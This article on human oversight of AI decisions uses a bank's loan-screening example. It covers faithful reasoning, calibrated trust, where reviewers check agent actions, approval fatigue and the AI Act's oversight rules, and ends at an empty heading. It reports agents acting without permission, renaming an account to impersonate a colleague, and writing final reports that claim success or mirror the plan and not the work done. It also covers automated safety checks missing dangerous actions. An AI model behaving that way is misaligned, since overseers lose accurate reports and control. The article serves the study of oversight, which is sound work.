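# Human oversight of AI decisions: inspecting the decision steps and knowing when to trust them

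## What human oversight, transparency and appropriate trust mean

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to change what the system does or what happens as a result. Hospitals, banks, employers and courts use AI systems to recommend decisions about people, and EU law requires human oversight for the uses it classifies as high-risk. AI systems make mistakes, and a person supervising them may catch those mistakes. Whether they do depends on how much of the system's working they can see, what they can change, and whether they have good reasons to trust it when they do.

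Suppose a bank screens loan applications with an AI system. A man applies, the system recommends refusing him, and the screen shows the five steps it took. It read his monthly income from his payslips (€2,400). It added up his monthly debt payments from a credit register (€960). It divided the payments by the income and got 40%. It compared the 40% with the bank's ceiling of 35%. It looked for grounds for an exception and found none. A bank employee now has two minutes to accept the recommendation or change it. However, €240 of the €960 is for a car loan that the applicant paid off three weeks ago, and the lender's letter confirming this is in his file. His real ratio is 720/2,400, or 30%, so he qualifies.

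The employee is the *reviewer*, the person who checks the system's decision and can change or stop it. The bank has a *human in the loop* because no refusal takes effect until she approves it. The five items on the screen are *decision steps*, meaning the intermediate reasoning, evidence, plans and actions that lead to an output. If a language model produced them, the text it wrote before its answer is its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The surrounding software also keeps an *action log*, a record of the commands the system ran and their results. Here the log would show that the credit register data was a month old, which the reasoning trace may omit.

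*Transparency* means making information about how an output came about available to a given person. The definition specifies a person because the bank can show the reviewer all five steps and the applicant none. Withholding some of the steps from some people is *confidentiality*. The steps the reviewer sees may also differ from how the system reached its decision. For example, it might have refused the applicant because of his postcode and then written five plausible steps about debt. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the displayed reasoning reflects what actually produced the output. If the steps are unfaithful, the reviewer could check every one and still not learn why the bank is refusing the applicant.

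The reviewer's *reliance* is whether she accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. Accepting this refusal would be overreliance, because the refusal is wrong. If the applicant had still owed the €240, rejecting the recommendation would have been underreliance. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Automation bias* makes this harder. It is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, such as the lender's letter, or to miss what the system does not flag. *Discretion* is the freedom to decide a case differently from what a rule or recommendation says. The reviewer has discretion if she may lend to someone at 36% who starts a better job next month, and the system has it if the bank lets it waive the ceiling by itself.

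### Before, during or after the decision

The bank could instead let refusals go out automatically while an employee watches the overall pattern and halts the system if refusals suddenly double. Or it could have someone review the week's refusals on Friday and reverse the bad ones.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. In datacraft's *Human oversight*, which adapts short definitions from the EU, a human in the loop intervenes in every decision, while a human on the loop intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system and its wider implications, and can decide when and how to use it.

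The Friday review has no label in that list, but it fits into a more recent scheme. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks at many outputs over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. It also includes a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. A Friday reviewer who notices a twelfth case of stale register data and gets the bank to fetch fresh data is doing systemic oversight. This protects next month's applicants better than fixing one case at a time, but it helps the current applicant less, because he may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate by the time she reverses his refusal.

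### What the reviewer needs

Putting a person in one of these positions is not enough to make oversight work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask when a person can be relied on to do that. There has to be an action that averts the risk, and the person has to know of both the risk and the action, be able to carry the action out, and want to. From this they derive four conditions, any of which the loan reviewer could fail to meet: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

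*Causal power* is the power to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She clearly lacks it if she can only watch. A harder case is the pseudo-option, Sterz and colleagues' term for an option that only seems to give a person influence. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. At the bank, an "override" button might send a request to a queue nobody reads, while the refusal letter goes out anyway. An unattractive option is still a real one, so she has causal power even if overriding means filling in a tedious form.

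*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which interventions exist and what they would lead to. She doesn't need perfect knowledge or an understanding of how the model works inside, but she does need to find out that the car loan is gone. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into parts, which helps to locate the failure. The information has to be available (is the lender's letter in the file she can open?), she has to detect it (is the letter on page 2 or page 31?), and she has to interpret it correctly (does she know that the register lags?). Two minutes may be enough for one of these but not for all. Seeing "refuse" before opening the file makes monitoring harder, because a suggested answer draws attention to whatever agrees with it.

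*Self-control* in this sense means being able to decide for any of the available actions and follow through. A bank clerk can lack it. At two minutes a case, she gets through about two hundred cases in a working day, and by the hundred and fiftieth she may be reading without taking anything in. Sterz and colleagues use the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Reliable systems make this worse. When the last three hundred recommendations were fine, it is rational to turn to other work, and after enough time without bad consequences this becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness.

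*Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. The reviewer has to want to prevent wrong refusals while giving other interests their due. She fails crudely if, out of prejudice, she deliberately overturns recommendations that favour applicants from a group she dislikes. A conflict of roles is more common. If her bonus depends on a low default rate, she risks it whenever she reverses a refusal, but loses nothing by letting a wrongful one stand. Sterz and colleagues point out that paperwork can also influence her decisions, since someone who has to write a report after each override may stop overriding when she expects to have trouble justifying it.

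Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are roughly the conditions philosophers set for holding a person morally responsible for something. This is the basis for the slogan that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the override button does nothing, the reviewer is not morally responsible for the refusals, whatever her job description says, and the bank cannot shift the blame to her.

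The four conditions can be criticised as vague, since they leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues concede this but defend the vagueness because effectiveness comes in degrees: a check that is good enough for a film recommendation may be hopeless for a loan. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view in a checklist on human intervention, which calls for oversight in proportion to the risk (EDPS, 2026). Its earlier paper, as summarised in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), has an overlapping list: the ability to intervene, access to information, and the operator's intentions and expertise. There is fair agreement, then, about what to assess, but much less about how much is enough.

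A second limitation is that all four conditions describe the reviewer, and a capable, well-meaning reviewer may still fail to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. They describe three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for instance when an application is in a language it cannot read. Error detection requires the reviewer to recognise a bad output that looks like any other. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, up to the point where person and system together do better than either alone.

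Synergy is a demanding standard because reviewers also do harm. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 loan refusals in a month and 50 are wrong. The reviewer reverses 30 of those 50, but she also reverses 40 correct refusals, lending to 40 people who are likely to struggle with repayments. Whether she has reduced harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and counting only the errors she corrected would leave out the ones she introduced.

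Judging by harm is the better standard in principle, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the reviewer, and a bank rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. The bank can, however, check the four conditions before it makes any decisions.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on systems such as autopilots and industrial controllers, written well before language models, provides the standard distinction between trust and reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which trust influences but doesn't determine, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect it. A loan reviewer with two minutes per case might strongly distrust the system and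 still click "accept" because she has no time to do anything else. She could also trust the system but reject its advice because she trusts herself more.

Asking people whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they use it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the experimental literature and concludes that measures of trust do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

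Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adds that trustworthiness always concerns something in particular, called a contract, and that a system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. "Predicts defaults correctly" is one contract and "does not discriminate by race" is another, and a system may keep one while breaking the other. The paper also argues that trust requires risk. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks losing a loan he deserves, so they may be trusting the same system with different things.

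Lee and See use three measures of how well trust matches trustworthiness. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trusting the system beyond its capabilities is overtrust, which leads to misuse, while trusting it less than they warrant is distrust, which leads to disuse. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the bank's system is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones, and four in five applicants are salaried. It is then right 90% of the time overall (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70). A reviewer who trusts it to be right nine times in ten is correct on average, but trusts it too much for self-employed applicants and too little for salaried ones. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular parts of the system or particular moments. The reviewer should trust the system's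 division more than its register lookup, and trust the lookup less as the data ages.

Jacovi and colleagues make a related point with a more extreme example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. If an explanation shows which kinds of case the model gets right, people can sensibly trust it on those cases even though its accuracy has not changed, because they can now tell its good answers from its bad ones.

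Trust can also be at the right level for the wrong reason. For Jacovi and colleagues, trust is *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so people who trust the polish will often turn out to be right. But their trust will not fall if the model gets worse and the interface stays the same, so a loan reviewer who trusts the polish could be misled when the bank changes its supplier. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it before and after they degrade the system. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) says that warranted trust should mostly be appropriate, but not all appropriate trust is warranted.

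Warranted trust can be extrinsic or intrinsic. *Extrinsic* trust rests on the system's behaviour, such as a record of past decisions that turned out well, and is only as good as the evaluation behind it. A record built on salaried applicants, for example, is weak evidence about freelancers. *Intrinsic* trust rests on the system's reasoning, which the five steps on the screen are meant to show. According to Jacovi and colleagues, it requires that the person understand the system's true reasoning and that this reasoning match what the person already regards as a sound way to decide. Displayed steps therefore cannot produce intrinsic trust if they are unfaithful, or if the reviewer does not know what a sound lending decision looks like, however clearly the screen presents them.

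Greater trust is not the goal, because raising the loan reviewer's trust would make her more likely to approve the wrong refusal. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They had accidents in mind, such as that of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Too little trust also causes problems. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Designers should want people to distrust a system where it cannot do the job, but a flawed system can still be useful to people who know where its flaws are.

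Human oversight can itself lead people to trust an AI too much. In-Mind's essay *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review treatment plans from an AI tool named DocBot. Patients may trust the plans more because a doctor signs them, even if the doctor cannot explain them and has no authority to change them. Similarly, telling the bank's applicants that a member of staff reviewed their application would reassure them just as much if that person could not override the decision.

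### Three trade-offs

In at least three places, the bank cannot give its reviewer full insight and full authority without drawbacks.

One tension is between *the reviewer's insight and the system's freedom to act*. A reviewer can follow a five-step rule in two minutes. A model that weighs several hundred variables might predict defaults better, but nobody could follow it in two minutes, or perhaps at all. Lee and See anticipated this problem. They noted that high performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, and that a simpler, less capable system may be the better choice where results depend on people relying on it appropriately. The same tension appears when the system acts for itself. If it may write to employers and request documents, requiring approval before each action lets the reviewer see more and gives them more chances to intervene, but it makes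 the system slower and less useful.

Another tension is between *consistency and the reviewer's freedom to override*. Two applicants with the same finances should get the same answer. A fixed rule ensures this, but it also repeats the same mistake for everyone with a recently repaid loan. A reviewer with discretion can correct that mistake. Sterz and colleagues report both the hope that people judge unusual cases better than machines do and the worry that people override accurate and fair outputs. The bank cannot allow only the good overrides. It can limit where overrides apply and ask for reasons, but then reviewers will fail to make some deserved exceptions.

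The remaining conflict is between *insight and confidentiality*. The more of the reasoning the bank reveals, the easier it is to find the stale car loan, and the applicant is best placed to find it because he knows he paid it off. But the full steps may expose other customers' data, a supplier's trade secrets, or the exact threshold a dishonest applicant would need to stay under. Showing everything to the reviewer and little to the applicant eases the conflict, but the applicant then depends entirely on a reviewer who does not know him and has two minutes to spot an error he could have pointed out at once.

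## Choosing which decisions a person reviews and at what point

Suppose the bank lets its system act as well as recommend. It can now query the credit register, email an employer to confirm a salary, ask the applicant for documents and send the final letter. Software that plans and carries out a series of actions like this is an *AI agent*. One application might take sixty actions, and the bank has to decide which of them should wait for a person's review.

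Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents write code and run commands on a developer's computer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of oversight work. *A priori control* means setting limits before the agent gets a task, such as listing files it may never delete. *Co-planning* means planning with the agent how it will do the task. *Real-time monitoring* means watching it work and stepping in, and *post hoc review* means checking what it produced. The interviewers asked about the time before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect their questions. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

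Many agents also ask a person to approve individual actions before they run. That makes five places where the bank could put its reviewer.

| Point of review | What the reviewer can stop | What gets past | Freedom left to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Whole kinds of action, such as any payment | Harm nobody foresaw | Full, inside the limits |
| The plan | A wrong approach, before any work starts | Slips in carrying it out, and departures from it | Free to carry out the plan |
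| Each action | That action, before it takes effect | Anything the reviewer approves unread | Very little, because it keeps waiting |
| During the run | The rest of the run | Whatever has already happened | Full until someone steps in |
| The finished result | Use of the result | Emails, payments and deletions along the way | Full for the whole run |

### What each point of review can catch

Limits set in advance take little effort, because one decision covers every later action, but agents don't always follow them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a hands-on test of commercial agents, found that Claude created an email draft without asking, although it was set to always ask. A rule based on one case also may not suit later ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found this in tests with simulated users, where an assistant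 turned single decisions into general rules. For example, if the reviewer lets the agent email one applicant's employer because the applicant agreed to it, a general rule allowing emails to employers would reveal the debts of the next applicant, who has told nobody at work about them.

A person who reviews the plan catches that email before anyone sends it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents that operate live websites, using four oversight strategies. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's ability to correct a problematic action nearly as much once it was visible.

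A plan also leaves out most of what can go wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in one of its commands. For example, a reviewer could approve the step "Query the credit register", and the agent could then query it with another customer's number. Some developers in the interviews nevertheless assumed that the plan accurately described the work, and one said he didn't care what the agent did in between.

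The agent's final report may not correct that impression. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, action logs and final reports from 5,851 real coding sessions. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the work. A reviewer who approved the plan and then reads only the report could be reassured that the two match, even though the action log records different work.

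Watching the run would reveal such departures, but the developers rarely watched. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning and noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Their agents' tasks were small and quick, so watching mattered less than it would on a job lasting hours. Correcting an agent halfway was also unreliable, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the instructions and start again.

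There is often something to catch, at least in runs that go wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of cooperating agents. The error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. (A language model did the annotation, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

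In the paper's running example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Anyone watching could have stopped it when it renamed the account. A reviewer who came in at the end would have found no code and an account that still had the wrong name. The Social Science Research Council draws a similar lesson from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where intervention was meaningful only if people could act before small divergences became failures.

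Reviewing the finished result leaves the system the most freedom but is hard for the reviewer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

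People who resolved the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who missed it, although part of that difference must be the time the repair took. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Right after a task with visibly failing tests, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. A single success may be enough to make people relax, though these numbers are small.

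An agent's own report is a poor substitute for inspecting its actions. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the final report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. *CURA* (2026), which tests alarms for agents that operate a computer, found that 90% of failed runs ended with a claim of success and none ended with a report of failure.

### Approval fatigue and the study of 1,053 testers

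Requiring a person to approve every action is often not a safe way to catch what the other points of review miss. Anthropic, the AI company that sells the coding agent Claude Code, explains why in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By default, Claude Code asked users before it ran commands or changed files, and they accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

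A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. To find out whether reviewers are fatigued, someone has to plant a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this while testing *auto mode*, in which an automated check replaces the user's approval. The check allows file reading and edits inside the project folder, and sends most other actions to a second language model, which can block them.

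Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of a coding study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

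The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused, so both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110. Requiring the tester's approval as well as the automated check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

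Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain this drop, but not why testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands near the start, when hardly anyone was tired. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, and others may never have expected to find any.

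Anthropic's data on ordinary use show a similar pattern. By August 2026, users were rejecting only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented. The 39% figure suggests that users read plans and are willing to object to them, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design. Claude presents a plan once, when the user is already thinking about the task, whereas a permission request interrupts her while she is doing something else.

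Users also found ways to avoid the requests. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If a bank makes its reviewer approve everything, she will probably look for a similar shortcut.

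### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells the automated alternative, so it had an interest in finding that users could stop approving actions by hand. It also chose the comparison, in which the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and that suits a check designed to block destructive and irreversible actions.

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully. People who know they are being evaluated, though, usually take more care. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but neither is likely to eliminate the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The decline over a session is less certain because Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was randomized. Testers who made many requests before seeing the command may have differed from the rest in other ways.

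A second comparison in the same article is much weaker. Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also flag sessions in the two modes for different reasons. The difference could be real, but this comparison can't establish that auto mode caused it.

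The automated check did worse on harder cases. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, it missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, which used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the check missed 81% of what it should have blocked, partly because some kinds of change never reached it.

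The 81% and 89% figures are compatible because the first comes from deliberately ambiguous cases and the second from blatant ones, and Anthropic has since changed the check. The independent test measured only the check, so the 81% does not show that people would do better on the ambiguous cases. But the user who gave an instruction knows what she meant by it, and the check lacked that information.

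There is still little outside evidence on the newer version. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which all 720 attempts to hijack its latest models with planted instructions failed under auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison responded on his weblog that he would like "more independent confirmation" (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's study is good evidence that people who click through a stream of requests catch very little, but it is much weaker evidence about how much a careful person catches when she reviews a few actions she understands. Anthropic seems to agree, since it still tells users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

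### When reviewing fewer actions stops more harm

If an agent performs 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful, a reviewer who checks every action and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones stops 1.4 on average. A filter could instead pass her 8 of the 10 harmful actions along with some harmless ones. If having fewer actions to read lets her catch half of the harmful ones she sees, she stops 4. That is almost three times as many, even though she never sees the two harmful actions the filter missed.

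These numbers are only illustrative. Filtering catches more harmful actions when the share of them the filter sends to the reviewer, multiplied by the share of those she catches, exceeds her catch rate when she reviews everything. Here, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with filtering, against 0.136 without it.

| Assumption | Stopped when she reviews all 1,000 | Stopped with the filter |
|---|---|---|
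| As above | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| She catches only 17% of what the filter passes on | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| The filter passes on only 1.9 of the 10 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| She catches half in either arrangement | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| The filter blocks its 8 without asking her | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The second row matters most, because 17% is about what Anthropic's testers achieved early in a session. The bank gains nothing from a filter that only keeps the reviewer as fresh as she was at the start. For the bank to benefit, she has to examine the flagged actions differently, with more time, more information or a stronger expectation that something is wrong. No study described here has shown that a filter achieves this for approval requests, so the 50% is an assumption the bank would have to test.

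In the third row, the filter misses 81%, as the earlier auto mode did on ambiguous cases, and full review catches more harmful actions. Full review also catches more in the fourth row, as it always will if the reviewer is equally careful with or without the filter, because a filter can only remove harmful actions from her view. The argument for filtering therefore depends on her being less careful when she has more actions to review.

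False alarms add to that volume. If the filter flags 5% of the 990 harmless actions, she sees about 58 actions in total, which takes just under two hours at two minutes each. If it flags 40%, she sees about 404 and may well be clicking through them again. Once her catch rate on flagged actions falls below 17%, she would do better with no filter.

Counting harmful actions also ignores how much harm each one does. Suppose the 8 that the filter finds would each cost the bank €1,000, and the 2 it misses would each cost €20,000. Reviewing everything then prevents 13.6% of €48,000, or about €6,500, while reviewing only what the filter finds prevents half of €8,000, or €4,000. A filter that misses the rare, expensive cases can therefore stop more harmful actions than reviewing everything would, but prevent less harm.

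In the last row, the filter would stop 8 harmful actions if it blocked everything it flagged. Asking the reviewer cuts that to 4 because she approves half of them. Her review helps only by releasing harmless actions that the filter would have blocked, which is worthwhile when there are many false alarms or when wrongly blocking an action causes serious problems. When an action is plainly forbidden, asking her only creates another chance to let it through.

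Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates how volume could wear a reviewer down. The simulated reviewer catches everything up to a capacity *C*, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, until it catches only one dangerous action in five. After ℓ reviews its reliability is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, it reaches the minimum at the 65th review. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions he had labelled himself. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while the best setting sent 64% of all actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed that reviewers tire, so the simulation was bound to show some harm from extra reviews, and it can't show how large that harm is for real people. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is very far from the 17%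 that Anthropic measured.

### What the system's freedom costs

Giving a system more freedom doesn't always reduce what the reviewer learns. When nobody reads an approval request, the agent waits and the reviewer learns nothing. Dropping such requests loses little insight and lets the agent work for hours without stopping. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though teams that chose to adopt it may differ from those that didn't.

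*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which agents with a person in the loop performed better than fully autonomous ones. People supplied context and preferences that the agents lacked, so some interruptions help the system as well as the person.

The developers in the interviews often made the agent's work easier to inspect by splitting it into pieces that they could test separately, each with a result small enough to read. This left the agent somewhat less free to shape the whole, but let it work on each piece without interruption. How much freedom they allowed depended on the stakes. One developer let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system.

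A bank can also limit what the agent can do and let it act freely within those limits. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment from which the agent can't reach anything that matters. Nobody has to review each action, but according to Anthropic, a sandbox takes a lot of maintenance and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The loan agent has to reach the credit register and the applicant, so a sandbox could cover only part of its work.

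*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a survey by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals for permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions they couldn't inspect or control very well. Neither option suits the bank, which would do better to sort the actions and treat them differently.

### Routing by reversibility, stakes and ability to judge

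The bank should first identify the actions it can undo completely and easily. The agent can go ahead with these, and someone can check the action log later. Reading a payslip changes nothing, and an edit to a draft is harmless if the bank keeps the earlier version. Anthropic uses the same reasoning when it lets Claude Code edit project files without a check.

A decision should count as undoable only if its effects can be reversed in time. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of 95 cases. It would not have recalled a message or restored a renamed account, and the agent would often have repeated a bad plan. If a bank takes several days to reverse a refusal, the reversal may also come too late for the applicant.

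Irreversible actions may be rare enough for careful review. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, 0.3% matched a list of irreversible commands. The list covered only a few kinds of deletion and overwriting, so the true share is higher, and it would be much higher for an agent whose main task is sending letters. Even at ten times the measured rate, a reviewer would read 30 of every 1,000 actions.

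The stakes of an action can matter more than whether it can be reversed. The agent can't unsend an email confirming that an application arrived, but nobody needs to approve that email. The agent could reverse a change to the bank's debt ceiling in seconds, but a person should approve the change first because it might affect hundreds of applicants before anyone noticed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists money transfers, deletions, password handling, permission changes and outside messages. The operator should explicitly assign some form of oversight to each of these, though not necessarily the same one.

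An action should go only to a person who can judge it. One developer in the interviews released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit". If the loan reviewer can't tell whether a foreign payslip is genuine, her approval adds almost nothing, and the bank should send the case to a colleague who can. The agent should not be able to take a high-stakes, irreversible action that nobody at the bank can judge.

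Sometimes it is unclear what a user meant. Anthropic describes a user who wrote "cancel my job", and an agent that picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An expert reviewer would have to guess which job the user meant, but the user could answer in seconds, so such questions should go back to whoever gave the instruction. The system can block clear violations, such as sending customer files to an outside address, without asking anyone.

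These rules still need a threshold. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* suggests that people help most at decision boundaries and anomalies, but says that the evidence does not establish the right cut-off, especially for someone who supervises many agents at once. Auto mode uses a simple trigger for anomalies, returning control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Attitudes to risk also differ. When Turan had language models play three reviewers with different temperaments, the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The bank has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can set what a filter flags.

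The reviewer would then check the loan agent's sixty actions at perhaps three points: the plan, any message to an employer, and a refusal before it goes out. The agent would read payslips and query registers unattended, with a sample set aside for review on Friday. A plainly forbidden action would be blocked without reaching her. She would spend her two minutes on the refusal, where the lender's letter can still change the outcome.

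## Giving the reviewer authority to override, and when overriding helps

The loan reviewer who finds the lender's letter still needs the power to reverse the refusal. EU law will require the bank to give her that power, but employers can easily take it away in practice. The power also lets her introduce mistakes of her own, so it matters how often people are right when they override a system.

### What the AI Act requires

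The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so its rules on human oversight cover the bank's system. Article 14 mainly binds the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, includes amendments up to July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build these measures into the system, such as an override button, or specify them for the customer to carry out,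 such as a rule that a senior colleague looks at large loans. Paragraph 4 lists what the reviewer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies | She knows that register data can be a month old |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept recommendations |
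| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "40%" is a debt ratio and not a probability of default |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can turn the refusal into an approval |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt all outgoing letters if refusals suddenly double |

Paragraph 5 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

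Point (d) gives the reviewer the authority to override. Point (b) is weaker, because a person can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 also sets no target for the share of the system's errors a reviewer should catch, so a provider could supply everything in the table to a reviewer who still catches almost none of them.

The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out its duties. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months in most cases, and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. Otherwise the bank can organise oversight as it likes. *Article 26* doesn't specify whether a reviewer still has the necessary authority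 if every override needs her manager's signature.

These duties do not bind the bank yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Articles 14 and 26.

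### The SCHUFA judgment and the meaning of "solely"

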